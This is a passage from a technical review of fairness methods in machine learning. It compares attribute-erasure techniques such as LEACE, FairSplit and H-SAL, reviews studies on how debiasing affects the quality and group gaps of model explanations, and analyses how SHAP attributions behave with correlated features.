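INLP can remove many dimensions even from the large vectors that real models use. In one test, *LEACE* compares the two methods at removing part-of-speech information from the 768-dimensional vectors of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

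### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE makes the groups' average vectors equal. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to each of two other conditions. The first is that no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (the usual training losses are convex). The second is that every linear model of the vectors has the same average output in each group, which is demographic parity for its raw scores.

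The guarantee does not cover non-linear probes. In the earlier example of two blood tests that match for women and differ for men, the average results are already the same for both sexes, so LEACE would change nothing. A small decision tree could still predict sex perfectly.

A linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when its average is the same for both groups. If a score is 1 for every woman and 0, 0 and 3 for three men, both averages are 1, but the woman scores higher in two of every three woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 2/3. A logistic regression fitted to the erased data does get exactly 0.5, because it minimizes its loss by giving everyone the same score.

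The equality is also exact only for the data used to compute the formula. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no tags such as "smiling". For 85 pairs of tags, they used LEACE to erase one tag from the vectors of four image models and kept the other as the task.

| Probe for the erased tag | AUROC after LEACE |
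|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| MLP, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row confirms the mathematics but gives an auditor no information about the photographs. The third row shows that a small neural network could still recover most of the erased tags. Passing a linear test after LEACE does not make the upper bound on the fidelity gap small, because that bound depends on the best possible probe.

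Erasure also had little effect on task performance in these tests, lowering AUROC by less than 0.02 on average for linear classifiers and by even less for MLPs. On short biographies, *LEACE* reports that removing gender from BERT's vectors lowered accuracy at predicting a person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points. LEACE equalises the average scores of all women and all men, but not the averages within each profession.

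Some researchers have tried to extend projection to non-linear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and uses the network's gradient to move each vector towards the decision boundary between the groups. Because this targets one network, another kind of probe may still predict the group. *LEACE* notes a similar problem with erasure based on kernels, a standard way to make linear methods non-linear. Protection against one kernel transfers poorly to others. It conjectures that no practical edit can stop every non-linear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

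### Splitting the representation

A network can also learn a representation in which deleting entries does erase group information. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask of zeros and ones to assign each entry of the vector to either a Fair Space or a Sensitive Space, and passes only the Fair Space to the outcome head.

Training starts with the ordinary prediction loss and then adds two terms. The first uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that compares how similar people's vectors are with whether they belong to the same group. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the groups are independent. If $z_f$ and $z_s$ are the two parts of the vector, this term is

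$$\rho_f\,\text{HSIC}(z_f, a) - \rho_s\,\text{HSIC}(z_s, a)$$

Making the first term small pushes group information out of the Fair Space and into the Sensitive Space. The second term pulls people with the same outcome together in the Fair Space and people from the same group together in the Sensitive Space.

The mask changes during training. For each entry, the method measures how much the values vary among people with the same outcome ($V_y$) and among people from the same group ($V_a$). It averages $V_a/(V_y+V_a)$ over recent batches and keeps the entry in the Fair Space if the average is above 0.5. For example, an entry with $V_y = 2$ and $V_a = 6$ in each recent batch averages 0.75 and stays, because it follows the outcome more closely than the group.

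The guarantee again assumes a linear outcome head. Shkabrii and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average raw scores. The limit shrinks as the Fair Space gets smaller and as its linear dependence on the attribute falls, and it grows when the smallest group is rare. In trained models, the limit was 2.0 times the actual difference on Adult and 14.3 times on COMPAS. The theorem doesn't limit how well a non-linear probe can predict the attribute.

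The probe results showed the same division. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for ordinary training and for FairSplit. UTKFace contains face photographs in three racial groups, and COMPAS here has four groups that combine gender and age.

| Dataset | Guessing | Linear, ordinary | Linear, FairSplit | MLP, ordinary | MLP, FairSplit | Task score, ordinary | Task score, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
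| Adult | 50 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| UTKFace | 33 | 69.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 60.6 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| COMPAS | 25 | 45.1 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 35.2 | 69.1 | 66.8 |

(The task score is average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases first, for Adult and COMPAS, and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for UTKFace.)

On COMPAS, the linear probe did no better than guessing, but the MLP still did better. On Adult, the MLP predicted sex almost as well as before, so FairSplit had mostly made the information inaccessible to linear probes. The gap between the probes was larger on celebrity photographs with a frozen image model, where linear probes for gender scored 50% to 64% across four tasks and MLPs scored 89% to 97%. Average precision on these tasks fell by 0.9 to 4.4 points.

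An MLP can still recover group information, even though the version of HSIC used in training can detect non-linear dependence. Training only reduces HSIC, in competition with the prediction loss, and the small dependence that remains can be enough for an MLP. The team also chose settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's task score, so a stronger setting might erase more but lower the score further.

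Fair predictions don't show that group information has been erased from a representation. One method in the comparison penalises dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, without acting on the representation directly. On the Adult dataset, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 19.4 to 1.9 points, yet the linear probe predicted sex as well as before (72.0%).

### Erasure without attribute labels

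All these methods require the protected attribute of each person in the training data, which many organisations don't record. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. The task is to predict whether other users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, will find an answer helpful. Ideally, the prediction would not depend on who wrote the answer.

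The H-SAL method turns each answer and its author's profile text into vectors. It finds the directions in the answer vectors that vary most closely with the profile vectors, and removes the top $k$. A profile may mention a job, a university or a first language, so one removal can affect several attributes.

This reduced differences between groups in many of the settings tested, sometimes more than erasure with the actual labels did. It could also make predictions of helpfulness less accurate, which is unsurprising because a profile reflects expertise as well as nationality or gender.

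H-SAL offers a weaker guarantee than LEACE. It removes a chosen amount of the vectors' linear association with the profile text, which hides gender only to the extent that the profiles reflect it. Shao and colleagues derive a condition under which the associations overlap, but give examples where they do not. Even when predictions differ less between groups, a probe may still be able to recover the attribute from the vectors.

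### When the outcome and the attribute are correlated

Even with better methods, erasure can cause unavoidable prediction errors. If a representation contains no information about sex, any model that uses only that representation must flag men and women at the same rate. If men and women die at different rates, the model must make some errors.

Suppose 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women die, and the model flags 15 of each as likely to die. Even with the best possible choice of patients, it misses five men who die and wrongly flags five women who survive. The error rate is 5% in each group, and the two rates add up to 10 percentage points, the difference between the death rates. Flagging both groups at any other shared rate between 10% and 20% gives the same minimum total, and a shared rate outside that range gives a higher one.

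Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general rule, which Shkabrii and colleagues restate. If $\Delta\pi$ is the difference between the groups' true outcome rates and $\Delta_{\text{DP}}$ is the model's demographic parity gap, then

$$\text{error}_{\text{men}} + \text{error}_{\text{women}} \;\ge\; \Delta\pi - \Delta_{\text{DP}}$$

The rule may have little effect in practice when the outcome is hard to predict anyway. A model that predicts survival for everyone would be wrong about 20% of these men and 10% of these women. These error rates add up to 30 points, far above the minimum of 10. The rule matters most when a model could otherwise be nearly perfect and the groups' outcome rates differ widely.

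Shkabrii and colleagues tested such a case using smile recognition in celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. They resampled the photographs so that only the difference between the groups' smiling rates changed.

| Difference in smiling rates | Average precision, ordinary | Average precision, FairSplit | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
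| 15 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 14.4 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| 35 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 35.4 | 17.4 |
| 45 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 45.7 | 20.3 |

The loss in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points, even though FairSplit left more of the parity gap. In the last row, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 45 − 20.3 = 24.7 points. Closing the parity gap completely would raise that minimum to 45.

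Perfect erasure can also make a representation reveal group membership among people with the same outcome. In the hospital example, the model flags 15 of the 20 men who die (75%) but all ten of the women who die. Among patients who die, any patient the model did not flag must therefore be a man. As He and colleagues prove, if the attribute and the outcome are correlated, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still informative about the outcome must depend on the attribute among people with the same outcome.

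Subtracting each group's average from its members' vectors can make this side effect severe. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. Having a tube is not a protected attribute, but it is strongly correlated with a collapsed lung, which appeared in 88% of X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

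Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and its average is 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among those without. After subtracting each group's average, the entry for patients with a collapsed lung is 0.12 if they have a tube and 0.89 if they don't. The entry used to reflect only the diagnosis, but now it also reveals the treatment. In the real data, among patients with the same diagnosis, subtraction raised an MLP's AUROC for predicting the tube by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure.

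LEACE did not backfire in this way, but it made linear models perform much worse. On the vectors of a network trained on chest X-rays, the AUROC of a linear classifier for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while an MLP's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The strongest probe could still predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, down from 0.934.

He and colleagues therefore propose a variant that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The linear classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as hard to predict as after LEACE (0.767 against 0.771), but across all patients it was easier (0.857 against 0.804). The variant suits a hospital that accepts whatever the diagnosis reveals about treatment, but not one that wants to guarantee equal overall fidelity, because that guarantee requires the features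 to be independent of the group across all patients.

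## Explanations before and after group information is suppressed

Even if a hospital perfectly erases sex from its network's vectors, doctors will still want explanations in terms of blood pressure and age, not vector entries. An explanation model that uses the original measurements still receives height, which correlates with sex, so it can still be wrong about the network's predictions more often for women. The independence argument guarantees equal fidelity only if the explanation model also uses the erased vectors.

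Most explanations of neural networks point to words or pixels, which still contain group information after it has been erased inside the network. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the erasure makes explanations more equal across groups. They also have to measure the gap between groups separately from average quality. If explanations score 0.60 for men and 0.50 for women, and debiasing lowers the men's score to 0.50, the gap closes without improving explanations for either group.

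### Hate-speech posts and the people they target

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gaps between groups. It uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts that annotators labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. The annotators also marked the words that justified an offensive or hateful label. The study groups posts by the people they target, such as women or refugees, regardless of who wrote them, and compares eight groups.

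It measures plausibility, not fidelity. The score is AUPRC, which is 1 if an explanation ranks all the annotators' words above the rest. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.

The team compared two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with a version of RoBERTa that added an adversary and rationale supervision. The adversary tries to predict the targeted group from the vector used for classification. Rationale supervision trains the model to predict the words that annotators marked.

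| Model | Plausibility, Integrated Gradients | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Plausibility, SHAP | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa with both additions | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

(BERT's first gap should probably be 0.11, because its explanations scored 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees.)

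The last row combines two additions, only one of which is meant to suppress group information. The team therefore also trained RoBERTa with each one separately.

| Training | Plausibility, Integrated Gradients | Plausibility, SHAP | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Rationale supervision only | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
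| Adversary only | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The adversary alone accounted for about three quarters of the total reduction in the gap. Rationale supervision did little to narrow the gap but raised average plausibility more than the adversary did. This is the best evidence so far that suppressing group information can narrow a gap in explanation quality, and that this effect isn't just a byproduct of better explanations.

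The team also varied the weight of the adversary while keeping rationale supervision on.

| Weight of the adversary | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP | Plausibility, Integrated Gradients | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.55 | 0.754 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.57 | 0.745 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.58 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.59 | 0.734 |
| 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.60 | 0.733 |

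(Macro-F1 is a measure of classification performance that gives each of the three labels equal weight.)

Both gaps shrank at every step. It is less clear how much classification performance fell. These figures show a drop of about two points, but in the paper's shorter table macro-F1 is almost flat, at 0.737 for a weight of 0.1 and 0.733 for a weight of 1.0.

The first row of the sweep should also match the run with rationale supervision only, since a weight of zero turns the adversary off. But its gap is 0.061 rather than 0.052, and its plausibility is 0.55 rather than 0.58. Those scores are closer to the run with neither rationale supervision nor the adversary. The 0.009 difference in the gap is larger than the effect of rationale supervision (0.006), but less than half the effect of the adversary (0.022). Every model used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

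The SHAP results add little support. SHAP covered only 1,400 rows, and the differences between groups were not significant for any of the three models in the main comparison. If the rows were spread evenly over the eight groups, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.06, so the final gap of 0.02 is surprisingly small for this sample size. Integrated Gradients covered 26,721 rows, and its gaps were significant for all three models, though only just for the last (p = 0.041).

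Talukdar and colleagues attribute the narrowing to less demographic information in the shared vector, but they don't report testing this with a probe. Earlier work on text showed that a new probe can still recover demographic information when the adversary can't. The gap may have narrowed because the vectors contained less information about the target, or because training with an adversary changed the model in some other way.

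Part of the gap may also come from how many words the annotators marked, and no change to the model would remove that part. A random ranking of words has an AUPRC about equal to the share of words marked, so explanations score higher for a group if annotators marked a larger share of the words in posts about it.

### Matching groups with and without the top feature

*Fairness and Explainability* instead targets faithfulness. The method trains a network to produce similar vectors for people in both groups who have the same true outcome. It then masks the feature that an explanation ranks highest for each person, runs the masked records through the network, and makes the resulting vectors similar too.

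A good explanation identifies a feature whose removal makes the prediction less accurate, so if the groups' vectors match both before and after masking, the groups should lose similar amounts of accuracy. The matching is among people with the same outcome, so an overall gap can remain if an outcome is more common in one group.

*Fairness and Explainability* measures two gaps. The share gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive one of the best explanations in the dataset. The quality gap is the difference between groups in the average quality of those explanations. The table gives both gaps, in percentage points, for an ordinary network and the matched one.

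| Dataset | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, matched | Share gap, ordinary | Share gap, matched | Quality gap, ordinary | Quality gap, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 6.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| German Credit | 39.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| Grades in Portuguese | 2.1 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Grades in mathematics | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

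The share gap fell on three datasets, but the quality gap fell on only one, by 0.2 points. On German Credit, the parity gap fell by more than 30 points while both explanation gaps grew. On this dataset, two other methods that make only the predictions fairer also had larger explanation gaps than the ordinary network.

These comparisons are noisy. German Credit has only 1,000 people, and the quality gap had a standard deviation of about nine points across five runs for both the ordinary and the matched network. The team chose the settings by an overall score that combined accuracy, fair predictions and explanation gaps, so they could pass over a setting with smaller explanation gaps for one with more accurate or fairer predictions. When they increased the weight of the matching term, the explanation gaps fell on the recidivism data but showed no clear trend on the other datasets. They did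 not use a probe to test how much group information was left.

### Average faithfulness and plausibility after debiasing

Two studies of text measured average explanation quality but did not compare it between groups. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained RoBERTa to recognise five medical occupations from 10,000 short biographies. In the training data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. They tried five debiasing methods and explained the models' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the input words.

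They also probed each trained network for gender, using biographies of people in five other occupations.

| Training | Probe accuracy for gender (%) | Faithfulness score | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 88.5 | 52.0 |
| Over-sampling the smaller gender in each occupation | 96.6 | 88.0 | 47.8 |
| Neutral pronouns, titles and names | 65.4 | 88.0 | 48.7 |
| Group robust optimisation | 98.2 | 88.4 | 48.8 |
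| Spectral decoupling | 96.0 | 88.5 | 49.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 96.2 | 87.3 | 45.5 |

(Group robust optimisation gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. The last two methods penalise overconfident predictions.)

Only the neutral wording suppressed gender. The other four methods made gender slightly easier to predict, so their results are not evidence of how suppression affects explanations. All five methods are meant to promote fairness, which is a good reason to use a probe to check whether they suppress gender.

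With neutral wording, faithfulness fell by 0.5 points. Plausibility, the share of the annotators' words that also appear among the model's top words, fell by 3.3 points. Plausibility also fell by 2.6 to 6.5 points with the other methods, so the loss doesn't seem to come from suppressing gender. The loss is also uncertain, because annotators had marked words in only 100 biographies.

To compare faithfulness across all models with the same test, Brandl and colleagues gave the highlighted words to a separate, larger RoBERTa model and tested whether it could predict the occupation. A high score therefore means that the words are informative about the occupation, even if the model being explained relied on something else. A debiased model could switch from relying on pronouns to relying on medical terms, or become harder to explain, with little effect on this score.

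The content of the explanations changed much more in a test with extreme training data, where all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. For female nurses, the ordinary model's top words included "mrs." and "she". With neutral wording, they were "nurse", "nursing", "nurses", "rn" and "diabetes". The gendered words could not appear in the new explanations because the method had removed them from the text. The F1 score for male nurses rose from 0 to 61.5.

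The team repeated the main experiment on 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, grouped by whether they were against an Eastern European state. With every method, faithfulness stayed between 77.0 and 78.8, compared with 77.4 for the ordinary model, and plausibility rose slightly. Debiased focal loss lowered the probe's accuracy most, from 75.0% to 63.0%, while faithfulness rose by 0.8 points and plausibility by 0.4.

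In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) got a different result with cases from the same court. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal texts, with a penalty based on the idea that people stereotype groups by warmth and competence. The penalty pushes apart the vectors of 38 pairs of opposite words, such as "sincere" and "dishonest". It doesn't target group information directly, and they didn't use a probe.

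They measured faithfulness mainly by sufficiency, defined here as the change in the model's predicted probability after masking all but the top-ranked words. Lower values indicate more faithful explanations.

| Tokens kept | SHAP, ordinary | SHAP, with penalty | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | Integrated Gradients, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
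| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

For SHAP, sufficiency got worse with all five random seeds. Comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the top words instead of keeping them, hardly changed. The demographic parity gap also hardly changed, going from 14.9 to 15.6 points for gender and from 11.9 to 11.7 for ethnicity.

The team then repeated the experiment with the same words in random pairs. Sufficiency got worse by about as much (from 0.123 to 0.162 with 5% of tokens kept), so stereotypes don't explain the loss. Without this control, one could easily have concluded that fighting stereotypes makes explanations less faithful. The feature-removal experiment on tabular data had no such control.

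Keeping more of the important words should bring the prediction closer to the original, but in the table it moved further away when the penalty was applied. Masking 90% or more of a judgment produces a text unlike anything the model was trained on, so the metric may partly reflect how the model reacts to such texts. The loss was also less consistent in other models. It appeared in two of three RoBERTa runs and was very small on average in BERT.

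The gender comparison is also weak because its groups do not separate women from men. The court's cases do not record the applicant's gender, so El Kacemi and colleagues searched them for gendered words, including both "she" and "he". The two groups are therefore 931 cases that contain a gendered word and 69 that contain none. The ethnicity comparison, with 136 and 864 cases, is more meaningful.

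### Where explanations point

Some studies test whether an explanation still points to a protected attribute or a proxy for it. This test concerns the content of the explanation and needs no human annotations.

In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained an image network to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs. They selected the training photographs so that wearing a necktie, a proxy for being male, correlated with smiling. They measured how much of each heatmap's relevance fell inside a rectangle around the necktie.

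Adjusting the cut-off for a positive prediction left the heatmaps unchanged, because they explain the network's score, which is computed before the cut-off is applied. Adversarial fine-tuning moved some relevance away from the necktie. Methods that remove a concept from the network's internal vectors moved the most relevance away. They also lowered accuracy and made error rates more equal between people with and without neckties, although they don't optimise for equal error rates. The results were similar for hats.

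Sztukiewicz and colleagues take this as evidence of a two-way link between fairer predictions and heatmaps that avoid the protected attribute. The link holds for a proxy with a known location. If the network relies on the face instead of the necktie, it may still infer a person's sex, and checking a rectangle around the necktie would not detect that. A probe for sex could have detected it, but the team did not use one.

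In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied text models and compared the importance explanations give to words that name a group with the model's unfairness. They measured unfairness by replacing these words, for example "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the predicted probability of hate speech changed. In debiased models, importance and unfairness still correlated well for some explanation methods, such as occlusion, which deletes a word and measures the effect. Methods that average signed scores over the entries of a word's vector did much worse. The team chose debiased models in which a lot of unfairness remained, so the result doesn't show that explanations would reveal smaller amounts.

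Wang and colleagues also found that a model can rely less on group words and still become less fair in another sense. After they trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped, swapping race words changed its predictions by 0.5 points on average, down from 3.2. But the gap between how often it missed hateful comments about Black people and about white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

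### Equal outputs from opposite contributions

Two groups can receive the same predictions for different reasons. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, show how this can hide differences from anyone who looks only at the outputs. In their networks, the last layer multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The contribution $\phi_k$ of entry $k$ is its value times its weight. The difference between two groups' average scores is then the sum of the differences in their average contributions:

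$$\bar{s}_{\text{women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{men}} = \sum_k \left(\bar{\phi}_{k,\text{women}} - \bar{\phi}_{k,\text{men}}\right)$$

The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. They cancel completely in the earlier example of four patients with two test results each. The women's results were (3, 1) and (5, 3), the men's were (1, 3) and (3, 5), and the black box added each patient's two results.

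| Average contribution | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Second test | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Total score | 6 | 6 | 0 |

High-risk women have high scores because of their first test, while high-risk men have high scores because of their second. The differences are the same whether we compare only low-risk patients or only high-risk ones.

The cancellation ratio measures how much of the difference in contributions cancels out when the contributions are added up. It is one minus the absolute difference in scores divided by the sum of the absolute differences in contributions. In this example, it is 1 − 0/4 = 1. If the contributions differed by +5 and −3, the scores would differ by 2 and the ratio would be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

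Özbulak and colleagues found ratios of this size in real networks. They trained 960 models to detect either skin cancer or glaucoma, an eye disease. The protected attribute was sex for skin cancer and race for glaucoma. They compared each group with the average for everyone with the same diagnosis. In models trained only to make outputs more equal, the ratio was 0.63 to 0.83. Adding a penalty on differences in contributions lowered the ratio to 0.29 to 0.46 and reduced the differences themselves by 43% to 82%. Balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points.

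The gap in error rates between groups also fell, by 9% to 39%, but the comparison favours the new method. The team tried 25 combinations of settings for each version with the extra penalty and only five for each version without it, then picked the combination and cut-off with the smallest gap on the test data. Trying five times as many combinations would probably produce some improvement by chance.

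Feature contributions can differ between women and men without creating a fidelity gap. For the four patients, the average result on each test is 3, so SHAP attributes the high-risk woman's extra risk entirely to her first test and the high-risk man's to his second. Both explanations are correct, and even an explanation that kept only each patient's largest contribution would match the black box exactly for all four. The earlier example had a gap because one rule had to use the same test for everyone.

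Contributions can also be equal for women and men when the network still holds group information. Suppose the network stored the sum and the difference of the two results instead of the results themselves. A probe could predict sex from the difference as accurately as before, but the black box would use only the sum, so the contributions would be the same for women and men. The size of the contribution differences therefore depends on both how much information a network stores and how it arranges that information.

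### Average quality and gaps compared

The table lists what each experiment can show about average explanation quality and about gaps in quality between groups. It omits the two studies of what explanations highlight, because they measured neither.

| Data | What training changed | Did a probe confirm suppression? | Average explanation quality | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech posts | Adversary for the targeted group | No probe | Plausibility rose slightly | Plausibility gap fell |
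| Credit, recidivism and grades | Groups' vectors matched | No probe | Not reported | Faithfulness gaps mixed |
| Biographies | Neutral wording | Yes, in large part | Faithfulness almost unchanged, plausibility lower | Not measured |
| Court cases, several debiasing methods | Depends on the method | Partly, for three of four methods | Almost unchanged | Not measured |
| Court cases, word pairs | Opposite words pushed apart | No probe | Sufficiency worse, comprehensiveness unchanged | Not measured |
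| Skin and eye images | Contributions equalised | No probe | Not measured | Contribution differences fell |

The two studies of court cases measured faithfulness differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Brandl and colleagues tested the highlighted words on a common reference model, whereas El Kacemi and colleagues tested them on the model being explained. The second test can detect a loss of faithfulness that the first would miss. The training methods also differed, and random word pairs reduced faithfulness just as much, so neither study shows that suppressing group information makes explanations less faithful.

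The adversary raised average plausibility by 0.01 to 0.02 for hate speech, and neutral wording lowered it by 3.3 points out of 100 for biographies. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Rationale supervision had a larger effect, which is unsurprising because it trains the model on the words that raise the plausibility score.

There is less evidence on gaps. The hate-speech ablation suggests that they shrink, while the matching experiment suggests no consistent change. The two measure different properties, so both could be right. El Kacemi and colleagues also cite Yang and Howe (2024), which found that making predictions fairer reduced the differences between groups' explanations, even without targeting those differences. The German Credit result shows that this does not always happen.

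I put the most weight on the hate-speech ablation because it separates the effect of the adversary from that of the other change, and the gap shrinks steadily as the adversary gets stronger. It would be much more convincing with several random seeds and a non-linear probe before and after training. None of these experiments combined such a probe with a measure of faithfulness or fidelity for each group, so the link between group information and fidelity gaps remains untested in neural networks trained to suppress that information.

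## What explanations can be trusted to say after group information is removed

Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman's loan application, and the explanation lists low income and a short job history. If the explanation is faithful, she can trust that the model used these two features, but not that it did not use her sex or that it treats women and men alike. Whether those further conclusions are true depends on what the developers removed.

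| What developers removed | "The model used these features" | "The model did not use sex" | "The model treats women and men alike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The column for sex | True if the explanation is faithful | True of the column, but the model may use proxies | Does not follow |
| Proxies for sex | True of the retrained model only | True only if the remaining features together contain no information about sex | True of group averages under the same condition |
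| Differences between the groups' average features | True, but the features have new meanings | False, because the adjustment uses sex | Average scores may match, but people with equal incomes get different scores |
| Group information in a learned vector | True, but hard to read | Depends on which probes the erasure defeats | Depends on the erasure method and the final layer |

### When only the column is gone

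Suppose the lender's model is linear and receives income, in thousands, and years in the current job:

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{income} + 3 \times \text{years}$$

Half of the applicants are women, who earn 40 on average, and half are men, who earn 50. Years in the job are unrelated to sex and income. In a linear model, as Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, note, the usual SHAP value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average:

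$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

The average income is 45, so the SHAP value for income averages 0.8 × (40 − 45) = −4 for women and +4 for men. Sex has a weight of zero, so its SHAP value is zero for everyone. Men still score eight points higher on average, entirely because of income.

In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in the Adult income data. When they retrained a model so that its output no longer depended on the sex column, the attribution to sex fell to zero, but those to marital status and relationship rose. The original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98% of test cases, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points.

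SHAP values can also be used to divide the parity gap among the features. A feature's share is the difference between the groups' average SHAP values for that feature. In the lender example, income's share is all eight points. Because the shares must add up to the gap, lowering the share for sex without narrowing the gap only raises the combined share of the other features.

### How correlated features share an attribution

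Computing SHAP values requires estimating what the model would predict if some features were unknown. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from random people. The conditional version fills them in from people who match the case on the known features. The two agree when features are independent but can differ widely when they are correlated. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but their KernelSHAP algorithm assumes independence and so approximates the interventional one, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out.

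Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the conditional version with two features. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. If the model ignores feature 1, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1 \qquad\quad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$$

The ignored feature still gets a share because it helps to predict the feature that the model uses.

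Suppose an auditor adds sex to the lender's list of features, coded −1 for women and +1 for men. Income has a standard deviation of 10, so its correlation with sex is 0.5 and its weight is 8 points per standard deviation. A woman and a man each earn 48, which is 0.3 standard deviations above average.

| Feature | Woman, interventional | Woman, conditional | Man, interventional | Man, conditional |
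|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Income | +2.4 | +4.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

The conditional version gives the woman's sex a share of −2, even though sex is not an input to the model and a man with her income would get the same score. Rozenfeld rejects this version because it treats correlation as causation. Kumar and colleagues explain that its defenders value this behaviour because it can expose a proxy, such as an address in a redlined neighbourhood.

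The interventional version, however, tests the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, and the model's predictions for such cases may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes researchers as still divided over which version to use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

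Interventional attributions are better than conditional ones for finding out what the model used, if the model behaves sensibly on unusual inputs. A conditional attribution to sex mainly shows that the other features contain information about sex, which a probe measures more directly.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues consider a protected attribute and another feature that matches it exactly. In a simple additive model, the attribute might get 12 points when listed alone but 6 when the auditor also lists its copy. Two auditors of the same model could therefore report different shares for the protected attribute.

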